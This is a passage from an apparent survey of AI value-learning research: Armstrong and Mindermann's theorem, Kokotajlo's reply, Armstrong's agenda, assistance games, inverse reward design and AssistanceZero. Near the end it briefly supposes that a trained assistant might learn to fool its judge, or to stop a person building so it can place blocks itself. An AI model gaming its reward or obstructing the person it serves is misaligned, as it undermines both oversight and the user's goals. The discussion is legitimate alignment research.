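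Armstrong and Mindermann compare their theorem to the philosopher David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption. Bob's behaviour corresponds to what is, and the reward function that a machine should serve corresponds to what ought to be.

Paul Christiano makes a similar point without a theorem. He imagines a machine with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The machine has to extract from this table any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem", and he thinks that even this version is far from solved. The machine can match the person by copying the table, but to do better it needs a model of the person's mistakes, which determines which behaviour it keeps and which it discards. Making that model predict more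 accurately is not enough to improve it, because a perfect prediction of Bob's behaviour would include his smoking whether or not smoking is a mistake.

Christiano accepts that simple models of error work for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people are close to rational. He doubts these models would work for designing a city or running a company.

### What a wrong guess could cost

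A cautious machine might look for a course of action that does reasonably well whatever Bob wants. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and co-authors to show how little this can guarantee. The *regret* of a policy is the best score that anyone could have achieved under the true reward function minus the score that the policy achieves. For any policy π that the machine follows,

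max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Regret(π′, R)

There is always some reward function under which the machine's regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

Suppose a robot must either hand Bob a cigarette or throw the packet away. The right choice is worth 1 to Bob and the wrong one −1, but the robot doesn't know which is right. If it picks one, it may score −1 when it could have scored 1, a regret of 2, which is the worst possible. If it tosses a coin, its average score is 0 and its regret is 1 whatever Bob wants, and no other strategy guarantees a lower regret.

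The bound describes what a machine can't rule out, not what will probably happen. A robot with good reason to think one reward function likelier than another could expect to do much better. To get such reasons from Bob's behaviour by Bayesian updating, it needs the probability of his policy under each reward function, which is

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, *p*) × P(*p*)

The last factor is the probability of each planner before the robot has seen anything. Without it, the robot can't compute the sum, so it can't begin. The obvious choice is to assume that simpler planners and reward functions are more likely.

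### Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

Many results of this kind matter much less once a learner favours simple explanations, a preference known as Occam's razor. Records of past sunrises fit both the theory that the sun rises every day and the theory that it rises every day until next Tuesday. We reject the second theory because its extra clause explains nothing.

Armstrong and Mindermann made it precise with *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. They then described three *degenerate* pairs, which fit Bob's behaviour but tell us nothing useful about what he wants:

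- An indifferent planner follows Bob's policy whatever the rewards are, and every reward is 0.
- A greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward is 1 for whatever Bob would do in each situation and 0 for anything else.
- An anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The reward is −1 for whatever Bob would do and 0 for anything else.

These extend the first three accounts of Bob's smoking to his whole life. Either he wants nothing and follows a rule, or he wants to do exactly what he does, or he hates everything he does and does it anyway.

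All three degenerate pairs are about as short as any explanation of Bob's behaviour can be. Suppose the shortest program for Bob's policy is 1,000,000 bits long, and each conversion from one kind of object to another takes 100 bits of code. If a planner and reward function fit Bob's behaviour, applying the planner to the reward function produces his policy. Adding 100 bits to a program for the pair therefore gives a program for the policy, so no pair can be shorter than 999,900 bits. Adding 100 bits to a program for the policy gives a program for any one of the degenerate pairs, so none of them has to be longer than 1,000,100 bits. The true explanation can therefore be at most 200 bits shorter than the degenerate ones.

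A similar argument shows that simplicity hardly distinguishes what Bob wants from its exact opposite. Take the true planner *p* and define a reversed planner, −*p*, which flips the sign of every reward it receives and then plans as *p* would. If it receives the reversed reward function −R, the two flips cancel:

(−*p*)(−R) = *p*(R) = π

The reversed pair fits Bob's behaviour perfectly, and its description is only two minus signs longer. Shah and colleagues' learner had this problem when it had neither known rewards nor initial training on a perfect planner.

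#### What is proved and what is conjectured

The first theorem and the regret bound hold without any assumption about simplicity, but the results about short descriptions depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could invent a language in which the program for the true pair is the single character 0 and every other pair needs an enormous program. Changing languages alters every program length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Their results about short descriptions therefore apply to "reasonable" languages, in which the conversions above are short. "Reasonable" has no agreed definition, but the assumption is mild because ordinary programming languages can flip a sign or find the largest of several numbers in a line or two.

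The remaining step is to show that the true pair is longer than some wrong one, since otherwise Occam's razor would not mislead a machine. The informal theorem near the start of the paper includes this claim, but Armstrong and Mindermann later label it a conjecture and call their arguments for it "mostly qualitative". They define a reasonable pair as one that agrees with human judgments about rationality, and point out that anyone who could formalise those judgments would probably have solved the problem already.

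They give three reasons for the conjecture. One is the amount of detail in human error. In a well-known experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods. A true account of those people has to specify the size of this effect for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. More generally, a true account determines how far every decision falls short of the best one. In the degenerate pairs the shortfall is the same everywhere, so none of this information is needed.

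Another reason is that judgments of rationality vary. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about the rational answer to some standard puzzles about gambling, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. A particular way of splitting Bob's policy into wishes and mistakes therefore carries information about whoever split it, and the policy doesn't contain that information. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule for finding people's real preferences, without success.

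Other measures of simplicity don't obviously help. A learner could also count how long a program takes to run, but the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy itself, and the greedy and anti-greedy pairs can be nearly as fast if the planner can read the reward function's code. Limiting only the planner's complexity, or only the reward function's, fails because each degenerate pair has one trivial part. Requiring both parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs but allow a mixture that treats Bob as indifferent on some days and greedy on others.

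### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his forecasts of AI progress, replied in 2019 that Occam's razor might be enough after all. He argued that Armstrong and Mindermann's results are compatible with the true pair, Bob's real wishes and real planning, being the shortest way to generate Bob's policy. If it is, then a program for a degenerate pair, which has to contain the policy, would contain the true pair plus some extra code.

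He thought the three reasons for the conjecture missed this possibility. Even if the true pair is very complex, that matters only if something simpler generates the same behaviour. The true pair contains more information than the policy, but so does any particular method of generating the policy. The long search for a theory of human preferences is no more discouraging than the long search for the laws of physics, which is also unfinished.

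Kokotajlo developed the comparison with physics to show that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain events by laws acting on initial conditions. A degenerate physics could start with an empty universe and have a "law" that lists everything that will ever happen, or put the whole list into the initial conditions and have laws that do nothing. Both fit every event, but most people still expect a preference for simple theories to lead to the real laws.

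Armstrong answered by comparing the pairs to compressed files. The true pair can be used to compute both the policy and a detailed record of Bob's biases, while a degenerate pair gives the policy and a blank record. If the record of biases is complicated and at least partly independent of the policy, the file that contains both must be larger. Kokotajlo replied that this assumes what is in dispute, because if the true pair is the shortest program for the policy, the record of biases adds no length. Armstrong accepted that this was possible, but saw evidence against it in the fact that nobody had found a simple way to get from the policy to the biases.

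Kokotajlo was right that the conjecture is unproven, and this gap is more serious because a small difference in description length can greatly change an explanation's probability. Researchers often halve the probability for each extra bit. If two explanations are each about a million bits long and differ by 200 bits, the shorter one is 2²⁰⁰ times as probable. The proofs don't establish whether the true pair is the shortest. If it is, a learner with enough computing power could become almost certain of it, but if a degenerate pair is 200 bits shorter, the learner would be just as certain of that wrong answer.

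The comparison with physics is less convincing. When two physical theories disagree about what would happen in a new arrangement of matter, physicists can build the arrangement and look. Bob's policy already includes what he would do in every arrangement, so no further experiment on his behaviour could decide between the pairs. A learner that settled on the shortest pair would still be assuming that this is the one it ought to serve. The reversed pair makes this assumption especially doubtful, since engineers describe planners that minimise costs as easily as ones that maximise rewards. Which version is a few bits shorter may depend on the language used to describe them, and a machine that chose the wrong one would work against everything Bob wants.

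Kokotajlo himself suspected that Occam's razor was insufficient, though for other reasons. He expected the simplest description of a human to have many interacting parts, rather than one planner and one reward function. People would then have to argue, partly on philosophical grounds, about which parts an AI system should be faithful to and which it should improve on.

### Evidence from speech and from brains

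As well as acting, people say things such as "I wish I could quit", and it seems perverse to ignore these statements when inferring their preferences. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's reply, one reader suggested requiring a learner to account for them, which would exclude the degenerate explanations.

But speech is part of Bob's behaviour, so his policy already includes every sentence he would say. The indifferent planner produces "I wish I could quit" just as it produces lighting a cigarette. Statements become evidence about preferences only if the learner assumes that people tell the truth about what they want, either usually or in certain conditions. Armstrong replied along these lines. The assumption is very plausible, but observation alone can't establish it.

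Evidence from brains is different, because the theorem is about policies and two brains can produce the same policy in different ways. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards give her a full house, kings over tens. Her opponent can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. This is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice decides to stay in the hand.

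Alice may stay in the hand because she wants to win the money and has worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may be attracted to her opponent, want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead to the same action. Armstrong and Mindermann write each version of Alice as a program of a few lines. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from her opponent's behaviour and stays in if it is below 50%. Anyone who can read the program can tell which Alice is playing.

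This works because the variables in the program have helpful names such as "probability of winning". Neurons have no such labels, so someone has to establish which pattern of activity represents Alice's estimate of her chances. This is known as the problem of *symbol grounding*. Even if the whole brain were labelled, a scan might find one process that drives Bob towards cigarettes and another that produces his disapproval of them. Both affect what he does, and the scan can't show which is his preference and which is interfering with it. The theorem as stated doesn't apply to a learner with brain data, but that learner still needs some assumption about what to look for in the brain.

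A similar objection applies to using facts about how brains evolved. Some researchers explain biases as efficient shortcuts for a brain with limited computing power in the environment where humans evolved. A learner could in theory use this explanation to choose which planner to assume. Armstrong and Mindermann note that this wrongly treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. Christiano similarly says that the most likely principled answer to what the brain is optimising is reproductive success, which isn't what anyone is looking for.

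### Normative assumptions

People judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day, and their judgements often agree. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. They called these *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

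The learners that model particular biases were therefore already using normative assumptions, such as noisy rationality, or Evans's decision to treat a hyperbolic discounter's choice of a doughnut as a lapse rather than a sincere change of taste. The theorem shows that the success of these methods depends on assumptions their designers supply, and that more data can't correct a wrong one. It doesn't show that the methods fail. Armstrong and Mindermann hoped to find a small set of assumptions that would let a machine infer the rest, because a learner that assumes too much can become very confident in a disastrous mistake.

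In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong compared this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means treating something as if it had beliefs and desires in order to predict what it will do. People instead take Armstrong's "preference stance" towards someone to find out what would satisfy them. Good predictions can justify Dennett's stance, but they can't justify choosing one of Armstrong's planner-reward pairs over another, because the pairs all make the same predictions.

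### Armstrong's research agenda

In 2019 Armstrong published "Research Agenda v0.9", a plan for choosing these assumptions and building on them. In *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode about the plan, he said that it had two parts. The first identifies the basic pieces of a person's preferences, and the second combines them into one utility function. He considered the first part more important, though people tended to argue about the second.

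Armstrong's central normative assumption is that preferences exist in *mental models*, the small pictures of the world that people use when they compare possibilities. For example, someone going to the cinema may imagine going alone and going with a friend, and think the second better. The model contains the film and the friend's presence or absence, and leaves out nearly everything else. Armstrong called such a judgment a *partial preference*. People can lie or act mistakenly, but he counted the judgment inside the model as a real preference, at least at that moment.

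This avoids the theorem because a mental model is part of how the brain works, not what the person does. Armstrong presented this as his chosen definition of preferences, not as a discovery of where they really are, and said that nothing in the universe forces anyone to agree with it.

#### Collecting the pieces

The system first has to recognise a mental model. Armstrong wanted to test what a pattern in the brain means by checking what it predicts. If a pattern reliably tracks whether the person is rich, for example, the system can treat it as representing wealth. Brain scanners can't yet do this, so a practical system would rely on substitutes, such as what people say when they have no reason to lie.

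At any moment a person has only a few such models in mind. To find others, the system would ask short hypothetical questions, or work out how the person would answer them. Armstrong limited these to "one-step" questions because a long conversation can create new preferences. He also gave less weight to answers about extreme situations, where familiar concepts may stop making sense. Someone who likes "natural" food may not know how the word applies to a distant future, but they probably associate it with being healthy, traditional and unpolluting, and the system could extend those ideas more easily.

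Each partial preference has a weight that reflects how strongly the person holds it. The system groups similar preferences and generalises them, so a fear of one dark alley becomes a wider dislike of violence and theft. Armstrong at first suggested standard machine learning could do this. A reader objected that he valued pleasant conscious experiences but had no way to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having one, and didn't see how machine learning could find out. Armstrong agreed that current methods couldn't do this, and said the difficulty belonged to the earlier step of working out what people's concepts refer to.

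#### Combining them

By default, the system would add up the weighted preferences about the world. Armstrong expected this to resolve many contradictions, because few preferences are so opposed that they leave no room for compromise. In his example, a generous person with murderous tendencies could satisfy both inclinations by doing charity work and playing violent online games. Preferences about what kind of person to be are more fragile, so the system would combine them without completely sacrificing any of them.

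People also have preferences about their preferences, or *meta-preferences*, which can raise or lower the weights of other preferences. Suppose Bob's pleasure in cigarettes has a weight of 5 and his wish to stay healthy has a weight of 4, so the total favours smoking. If he also wishes that his cravings had less power over him, and this halves the weight of the pleasure to 2.5, the total favours quitting.

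The example shows how much depends on the meta-preferences. A craving can feel more intense than a concern about lung disease, so a system that measured weights only by intensity could make the same mistake as a learner that counts cigarettes. Meta-preferences can correct this, but they need weights too, and someone has to decide how to set those weights. Meta-preferences can also refer to themselves, and Armstrong had no full solution for ones such as "simple meta-preferences should count for less", which is itself a simple meta-preference. He was more worried about people's tendency to reject any set of values because a machine had told them it was theirs.

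Armstrong aimed for an "adequate" result instead of an ideal one. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he said he was wary of methods that have people reflect until their values approve of themselves. Such a process can settle far from where it started, and nothing in its definition brings it back. His approach clearly differs from Yudkowsky's proposal on this point. Armstrong's system would correct preferences that depend on factual errors but otherwise stay close to the person as they are, so a bigot's utility function would be bigoted. His plan did not cover how to combine different people's utility functions.

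Armstrong argued that even a rough version of the approach would prevent the worst outcomes. For example, a system might notice that human company is sometimes painful and therefore abolish it. But nearly everyone would say that total loneliness is worse, and a system intelligent enough to be dangerous could predict this. The argument covers failures that people would recognise immediately, but it applies much less well to gradual changes that seem acceptable at each step. Armstrong also proposed a test of the approach, which fails if small changes in how the system combines preferences ever lead to disaster.

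Armstrong's method produces a utility function, so it is open to the objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that some values can't be ranked on one scale. Armstrong knew that human preferences don't naturally form a utility function. He chose one because he expected it to remain stable when a powerful system modifies itself, and he thought a looser set of preferences might drift into something nobody had chosen.

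### What came of the plan

The 2019 agenda contains definitions, default rules and an argument that they fit together, but no working system or experiment. The closest thing to a demonstration of reading preferences from a mind's internal workings was the pair of short poker programs, whose variables already had names. Armstrong said that he saw many gaps in the implementation but no large gaps in the concepts. He added that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, who hoped to make major progress on AI in one summer, could have claimed the same.

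A later plan along the same lines, *New year, new research agenda post*, says that "we really don't know how to do value learning", even with unlimited computing power. It proposes that a machine should consider a huge number of models of a person, each including a claim about what the person values, and score them by a set of starting rules. The machine would then revise the rules to fit how the person wants to be understood. For example, one could predict a smoker's behaviour very well by assuming that he wants cigarettes, but he wants anyone modelling him to treat the cigarettes as an addiction. The plan lists steps that nobody knows how to carry out, which it calls "miracles". One is deciding which judgments about bias and true preference to build into the starting rules, which is the same problem Armstrong and Mindermann described.

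Armstrong left FHI and in 2022 co-founded the company Aligned AI with Rebecca Gorman. It concentrated on *concept extrapolation*, its term for getting a system to extend a concept correctly from its training examples to unfamiliar situations. This could help a system generalise a person's partial preferences once it has them, but it does not identify those preferences in the person's mind, which Armstrong had considered the most important part of the agenda.

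## Keeping the AI uncertain and letting people teach it

Armstrong wanted a machine to find a person's preferences in the workings of their mind. Researchers at CHAI gave the person a more active role. Someone who knows that a machine is trying to learn what they want can explain it, demonstrate it and correct the machine's mistakes, and a machine that is uncertain about what they want has a reason to learn from these responses.

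Russell built this idea into three principles in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. A machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, it should start out unsure what they are, and it should treat what people do as the evidence about those preferences. CHAI (2020) contrasted the standard model, in which designers give a machine a fixed objective, with a "new model" in which people keep giving the machine information about their preferences while it runs. CHAI expected such machines to act cautiously, defer to people and let people switch them off. Its researchers examined this claim in a model called the off-switch game.

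The approach was partly a response to a cruder plan. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective by a researcher who worked on assistance, describes this plan as collecting a vast record of human behaviour, such as the internet, using IRL to extract a reward function from it, and training an AI system to maximise that function. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues pointed out two flaws in using IRL this way.

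The first problem is easy to fix. A robot that watches someone in the morning can infer that they want coffee. Its objective should then be to get the person what they want, not to get coffee for itself.

The second flaw is that IRL assumes the person is just doing the task well while the robot watches. Making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher would show the robot where the spare coffee is and what to do if the pot is left on the heat. The robot might ask what a button does, or make a bad cup and let the person correct its mistakes.

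### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called their model cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and researchers now usually call it an *assistance game*. It has two players, a person H and a robot R, and the following parts:

- a set of states, a set of actions for each player, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state once both have acted
- a set of possible preferences, one of which, θ, is the person's own. Both players know how likely each possibility was at the start, but only the person knows θ
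- a single reward function, R(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), which gives both players the same reward
- a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less.

In each round, both players see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. The best pair of policies maximises the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ R(*s*ₜ, *a*ᴴₜ, *a*ᴿₜ; θ)

The person teaches and the robot learns because both receive more reward when the robot has a better idea of θ, not because a rule requires it.

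### Why a good teacher doesn't just act well

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrated this with a two-turn game. The person goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is a number from 0 to 1.

Suppose θ = 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. If they ignore the robot, they make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that assumes they are ignoring it concludes only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each item, their own turn is worth 1, which is 0.02 less. But the robot then infers that they value both items about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

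Making one of each is best when 1 + 50 is more than both 92θ, the value of 92 paperclips, and 92(1 − θ), the value of 92 staples. This is true when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 to 0.554. Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. A robot that knows about the wider range still does best to make 50 of each when it sees one of each, so neither player has a reason to change strategy.

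The researchers then tested teaching in a simulation. For the first half of each game, a simulated person steered a robot around a grid. In the second half, the robot started from a random square and chose its own moves. It learned by IRL and assumed that the person had simply been collecting rewards. One kind of teacher did exactly that. The other chose a path that maximised

reward collected − η × (distance between the path's features and those the robot would expect)²

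Here the features describe the parts of the map a path covers, and the expected features are the average that the person's true preferences would produce. The number η sets how much reward the teacher will give up to be clear. On one map with two rewarding areas, the first teacher went straight to the better area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the other, while the second teacher visited both.

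Across 500 random sets of preferences, the robot did better with the second teacher on all three measures, including how much reward it lost by not knowing the true preferences. It also learned best when it expected the teacher to make some mistakes. If it expected none, too many reward functions fitted the same path.

Both players in this experiment were programs, and the teacher had an accurate model of how the robot would interpret its path. The result shows that deliberate teaching can help even when the robot isn't designed to expect it, but the experiment didn't test how well real people would teach.

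### A written reward as evidence

Designers also teach a machine when they write a reward function. The designers who told a machine to maximise the harvest were thinking only of the village's fields, and their reward function was a reasonable guide as long as drinking water was plentiful. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* that a machine should treat a written reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind.

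*Inverse reward design* assumes that designers choose reward functions in the way that noisily rational people choose drinks:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(α × true value of the resulting behaviour in training)

The machine works out how each reward the designer could have written would make it behave in the training environment, and how good that behaviour would be under each possible true reward. It then uses Bayesian updating to infer the true reward from the one the designer wrote.

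For example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot with a reward function for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. She tests it on maps of grass and dirt, and never thinks about lava. Her function would have produced the same good behaviour on those maps however she felt about lava, so the robot learns nothing from it about the value of lava.

Suppose reaching the target is worth 20 and each step subtracts 1. A short route takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, while a long route takes eight steps and avoids the lava. The robot assigns equal probability to three possible values for crossing lava.

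| True value of crossing lava | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 16 | 12 |
| +10 | 26 | 12 |

A robot that takes Alice's function literally gives lava a value of 0 and drives through it. Uncertainty alone doesn't prevent this, because the short route through the lava still has the higher average value, 16 against 12. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the long route around the lava.

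The worst case depends on the baseline the robot measures rewards against. If it scores each route relative to the short one, the short route gets 0 in every row and the long route gets 6, −4 and −14. The long route now has the lower worst-case score, so the robot crosses the lava. The researchers tried several baselines and got the best results by comparing each route with the robot's typical experience in training, which made it prefer familiar ground when it was uncertain.

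In their simulations, 5% of the squares on the test maps were lava. The robot that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than one that followed the written reward literally. This also held in a harder version, where the robot had 50 noisy measurements of each square and no label for lava. Every method did worse when a classifier first sorted the squares into dirt, grass and target, because the classifier had not been trained on lava and could mistake it for a target.

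The method also helped when two sensors that had always matched in training gave different readings for lava, which registered as a target on one and as grass on the other. The robot couldn't tell which sensor Alice had meant it to rely on, so it went to a target that registered as one on both. Soares wanted a system to detect this kind of gap in its training examples.

Caution can also make the robot miss rewards, though. If the strange squares were gold, worth 10 each, the robot would still take the long route and get 12 instead of 26. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this and expected the robot would need to ask its designer questions. The method also fails if none of the reward functions it considers is close to the true one, and it assumes that designers make random errors instead of systematic ones.

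### Choosing what to ask

FHI's connection to this work was Sören Mindermann, Armstrong's co-author on the theorem about planners and rewards. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) had the system choose its own questions. All four authors, however, gave Berkeley as their affiliation.

In their example, Alice is programming an assistant to buy flights. She likes low prices, but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She first writes a reward function that counts only the price, and the assistant chooses a $6 flight with a stop. When she adds a penalty for stops, it chooses a $7 non-stop flight, and she thinks she has finished. But none of its choices has reminded her to penalize overnight flights, so the next time it shops, it buys one.

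Inverse reward design would not correct this, because it learns from Alice's function only that the $7 flight was the best one available. In the active version, Alice chooses between two reward functions, one that would pick an $8 daytime flight and one that would pick a $6 overnight flight. Neither is her favourite, but when she chooses the first, the assistant learns that she would pay at least $2 more to avoid flying overnight.

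The system picks the question with the highest expected *information gain*:

uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the true reward were known

The second term rules out questions whose answers are hard to predict only because Alice would choose at random. Suppose the system thinks she is equally likely to give either answer to a question, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If her answer depends entirely on how much she dislikes overnight flights, knowing her true reward would remove all the uncertainty, so the question is worth 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the two flights are so alike that she has no preference, knowing her true reward would not help predict her answer, so the question is worth 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

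Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on simulated flight shopping and on a grid with 20 objects that the robot had to approach or avoid. In most tests, the system started with a million candidate reward functions and asked 20 questions. It made much better decisions in new environments after well-chosen questions than after random questions or ordinary inverse reward design, and it often found the true reward exactly. Questions that offered many reward functions to choose from were more useful at first, but questions with fewer options became better once the system had a rough estimate of what the designer wanted.

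These tests favoured the method, because a program supplied the answers and made errors at exactly the rate the learner assumed. In one test, the researchers made the learner assume that each feature contributed separately to the reward, when the features actually interacted. The learner became confident but still made bad decisions. The method also can't learn about a feature missing from the training environment, so it would not have asked Alice about lava. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) later built on both methods and combined questions with cautious planning, again in a small grid.

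### Asking at the right moment

Inverse reward design and ordinary IRL first learn a reward function and then optimise it, whereas in an assistance game a single policy does both. Shah and co-authors compared the two approaches in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), which was the subject of a talk at NeurIPS that December.

Suppose Ana is in the shower and will come downstairs in five minutes. Her robot doesn't know whether she wants tea or coffee. Boiling the water takes five minutes, and making either drink then takes two more. If the robot has to finish learning before it acts, it waits for her, asks, and then needs seven minutes to make the drink. If it can plan to ask later, it boils the water while she is in the shower, because both drinks need hot water. It asks when she comes down, and her drink is ready two minutes later.

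The second robot can also ask fewer questions. If Ana says tea, it doesn't need to know how she likes her coffee, and it needs to know what she thinks of slightly sour milk only if the milk has gone sour. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) cites Shah's comparison for the advantage that an assistant can focus on reducing the uncertainty that affects its decisions. The questions in active inverse reward design are less focused, because the formula for information gain counts learning about the reward even when the answer would not change what the system does.

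Once the robot has a fixed model of how Ana behaves, its side of the game becomes a problem for one agent with incomplete information. The solution then looks much like Dewey's rule, which also accounts for what the agent might learn later. Unlike Dewey's rule, the assistance game specifies that the evidence comes from a person who is pursuing the same reward and may be trying to help.

Learning a reward function separately still has the practical advantage that people can inspect the function or test it on new cases before they let a powerful system optimise it. An assistant's estimates of what people want, by contrast, may be spread throughout its policy.

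### The cost of computing and the model of the person

Games in which two players each have private information are extremely hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that assistance games are easier, because θ is the only private information. The game can be treated as if a coordinator who doesn't know θ gives both players their instructions. The robot then needs to remember only the current state and the current probability of each possible θ, not the whole history of the game.

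The coordinator still has a large job, because it has to tell the person what to do for every possible θ. With five actions and ten possible preferences, it has 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, sets of instructions to choose from at each turn. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced the work by an exponential factor by using the fact that the person already knows everything relevant. This let them solve larger games, in which the simulated person taught the robot and the robot treated the person's actions as teaching.

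No coordinator can program a real person, however, so the robot has to predict how people will behave, and a wrong prediction can lead to a worse outcome. Suppose someone with θ = 0.3 makes one paperclip and one staple out of habit. The robot takes this as a lesson and makes 50 of each, worth 50, when 90 staples would have been worth 63. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) reports a similar problem in simulations of people who were still learning which of several options gave the highest reward. A robot that assumed they were noisily rational experts could leave them worse off than if they had no help.

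Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to assistance games when the robot can ask questions, because the robot has to assume how people's preferences lead to their answers. The game does at least make this assumption explicit in its model of the person.

It also assumes that preferences stay the same, and it uses one person to represent everyone the robot affects. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested extending it to groups with competing aims, which would bring back the problems of combining values that Baum described.

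*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) tries to avoid modelling the person's rewards, on the grounds that a slightly wrong reward function can lead an assistant to do serious harm. Its assistant instead tries to increase the person's *empowerment*, roughly how much their actions can affect what happens over the next several steps. This approach may be safer when the assistant has little idea what someone wants. But if Ana wants a cup of tea, the assistant might give her more options in the kitchen without making the tea. It would also empower somebody who meant to hurt her.

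### Assistance in a much larger game

For years, researchers studied assistance games with about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, and an assistant helps without having seen the plan. Each correct change to a block earns both players one point, and each wrong change loses them one.

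A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Most of the assistant's early guesses about where to put blocks were wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. The researchers improved its results a little by rewarding it only for its own blocks, but warned that it might then learn to stop the person from building so it could place the blocks itself.

The AssistanceZero method separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The system then uses those predictions to simulate different sequences of moves and choose between them, much as a chess program does.

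The researchers also compared eight models of the person, using records of five people building houses. Two models assumed that people choose nearly the best actions for their goal. These predicted real actions badly and built much too fast, finishing about 80% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for real people. Models that only imitated people predicted real actions well but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated. A model that combined imitation with planning came close to the real pace, finishing 26% in three minutes and 91% in twenty, by which time real people had finished 95%. The researchers used this model to train their final assistant.

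They compared this assistant with two others that learned by imitation. One predicted a person's next action, as a code-completion tool does. The other had further training on records of an expert human assistant, which resembles an early stage of chatbot training. The table gives the results with a simulated person.

| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the person | Share built by the assistant |
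|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Trained in the assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant from the assistance game than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. It could also start on jobs such as digging the foundations before it knew much about the house, just as Ana's robot could boil the water.

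The result shows that an assistance game can work even when the number of possible goals is huge. But the task was much easier than learning someone's values. The researchers gave each participant a blueprint to follow, so the goal was exact and fixed, and the assistant had trained on many similar houses. They also did not compare their method with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, because it is hard to judge a single move on its own, such as a step to the left.

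Theorists have also studied games that the same two players repeat many times. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues consider an assistant that sees what the person does but not the situation the person is responding to. They give what they describe as the first provably efficient learning methods for such games, and they measure success by how far the pair's results fall short of what the best joint policies, chosen in hindsight, would have achieved.

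Laidlaw and colleagues also proposed a way to train language models in assistance games, but they did not test it. The messages between the person and the assistant would be the actions, and θ would be a description of a task that only the person has seen. One language model would play the person, and another would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. Since the score would depend on the whole conversation, the assistant would have a reason to ask what the person meant. In a programming task, the judge could use tests that the person never sees, so the assistant would gain by fixing bugs the person had missed.

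This would remove one reason to deceive the person, because pleasing them would no longer be enough. But an assistant in training would still be rewarded for whatever the judge accepted, so it might learn to fool the judge. The assistant would also learn about people from a language model's imitation of them. The Minecraft researchers could check their models against records of real builders, and a model of how people express their wishes in conversation would need a similar check.

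## Learning tasks and judgments instead of a full set of values

Each builder in the Minecraft experiment wanted a particular house, and the assistant could help without knowing what else the builder cared about. Most requests for help are similarly limited. Christiano argued that AI systems that learn only enough to meet such requests might help people much more than most safety researchers assumed.

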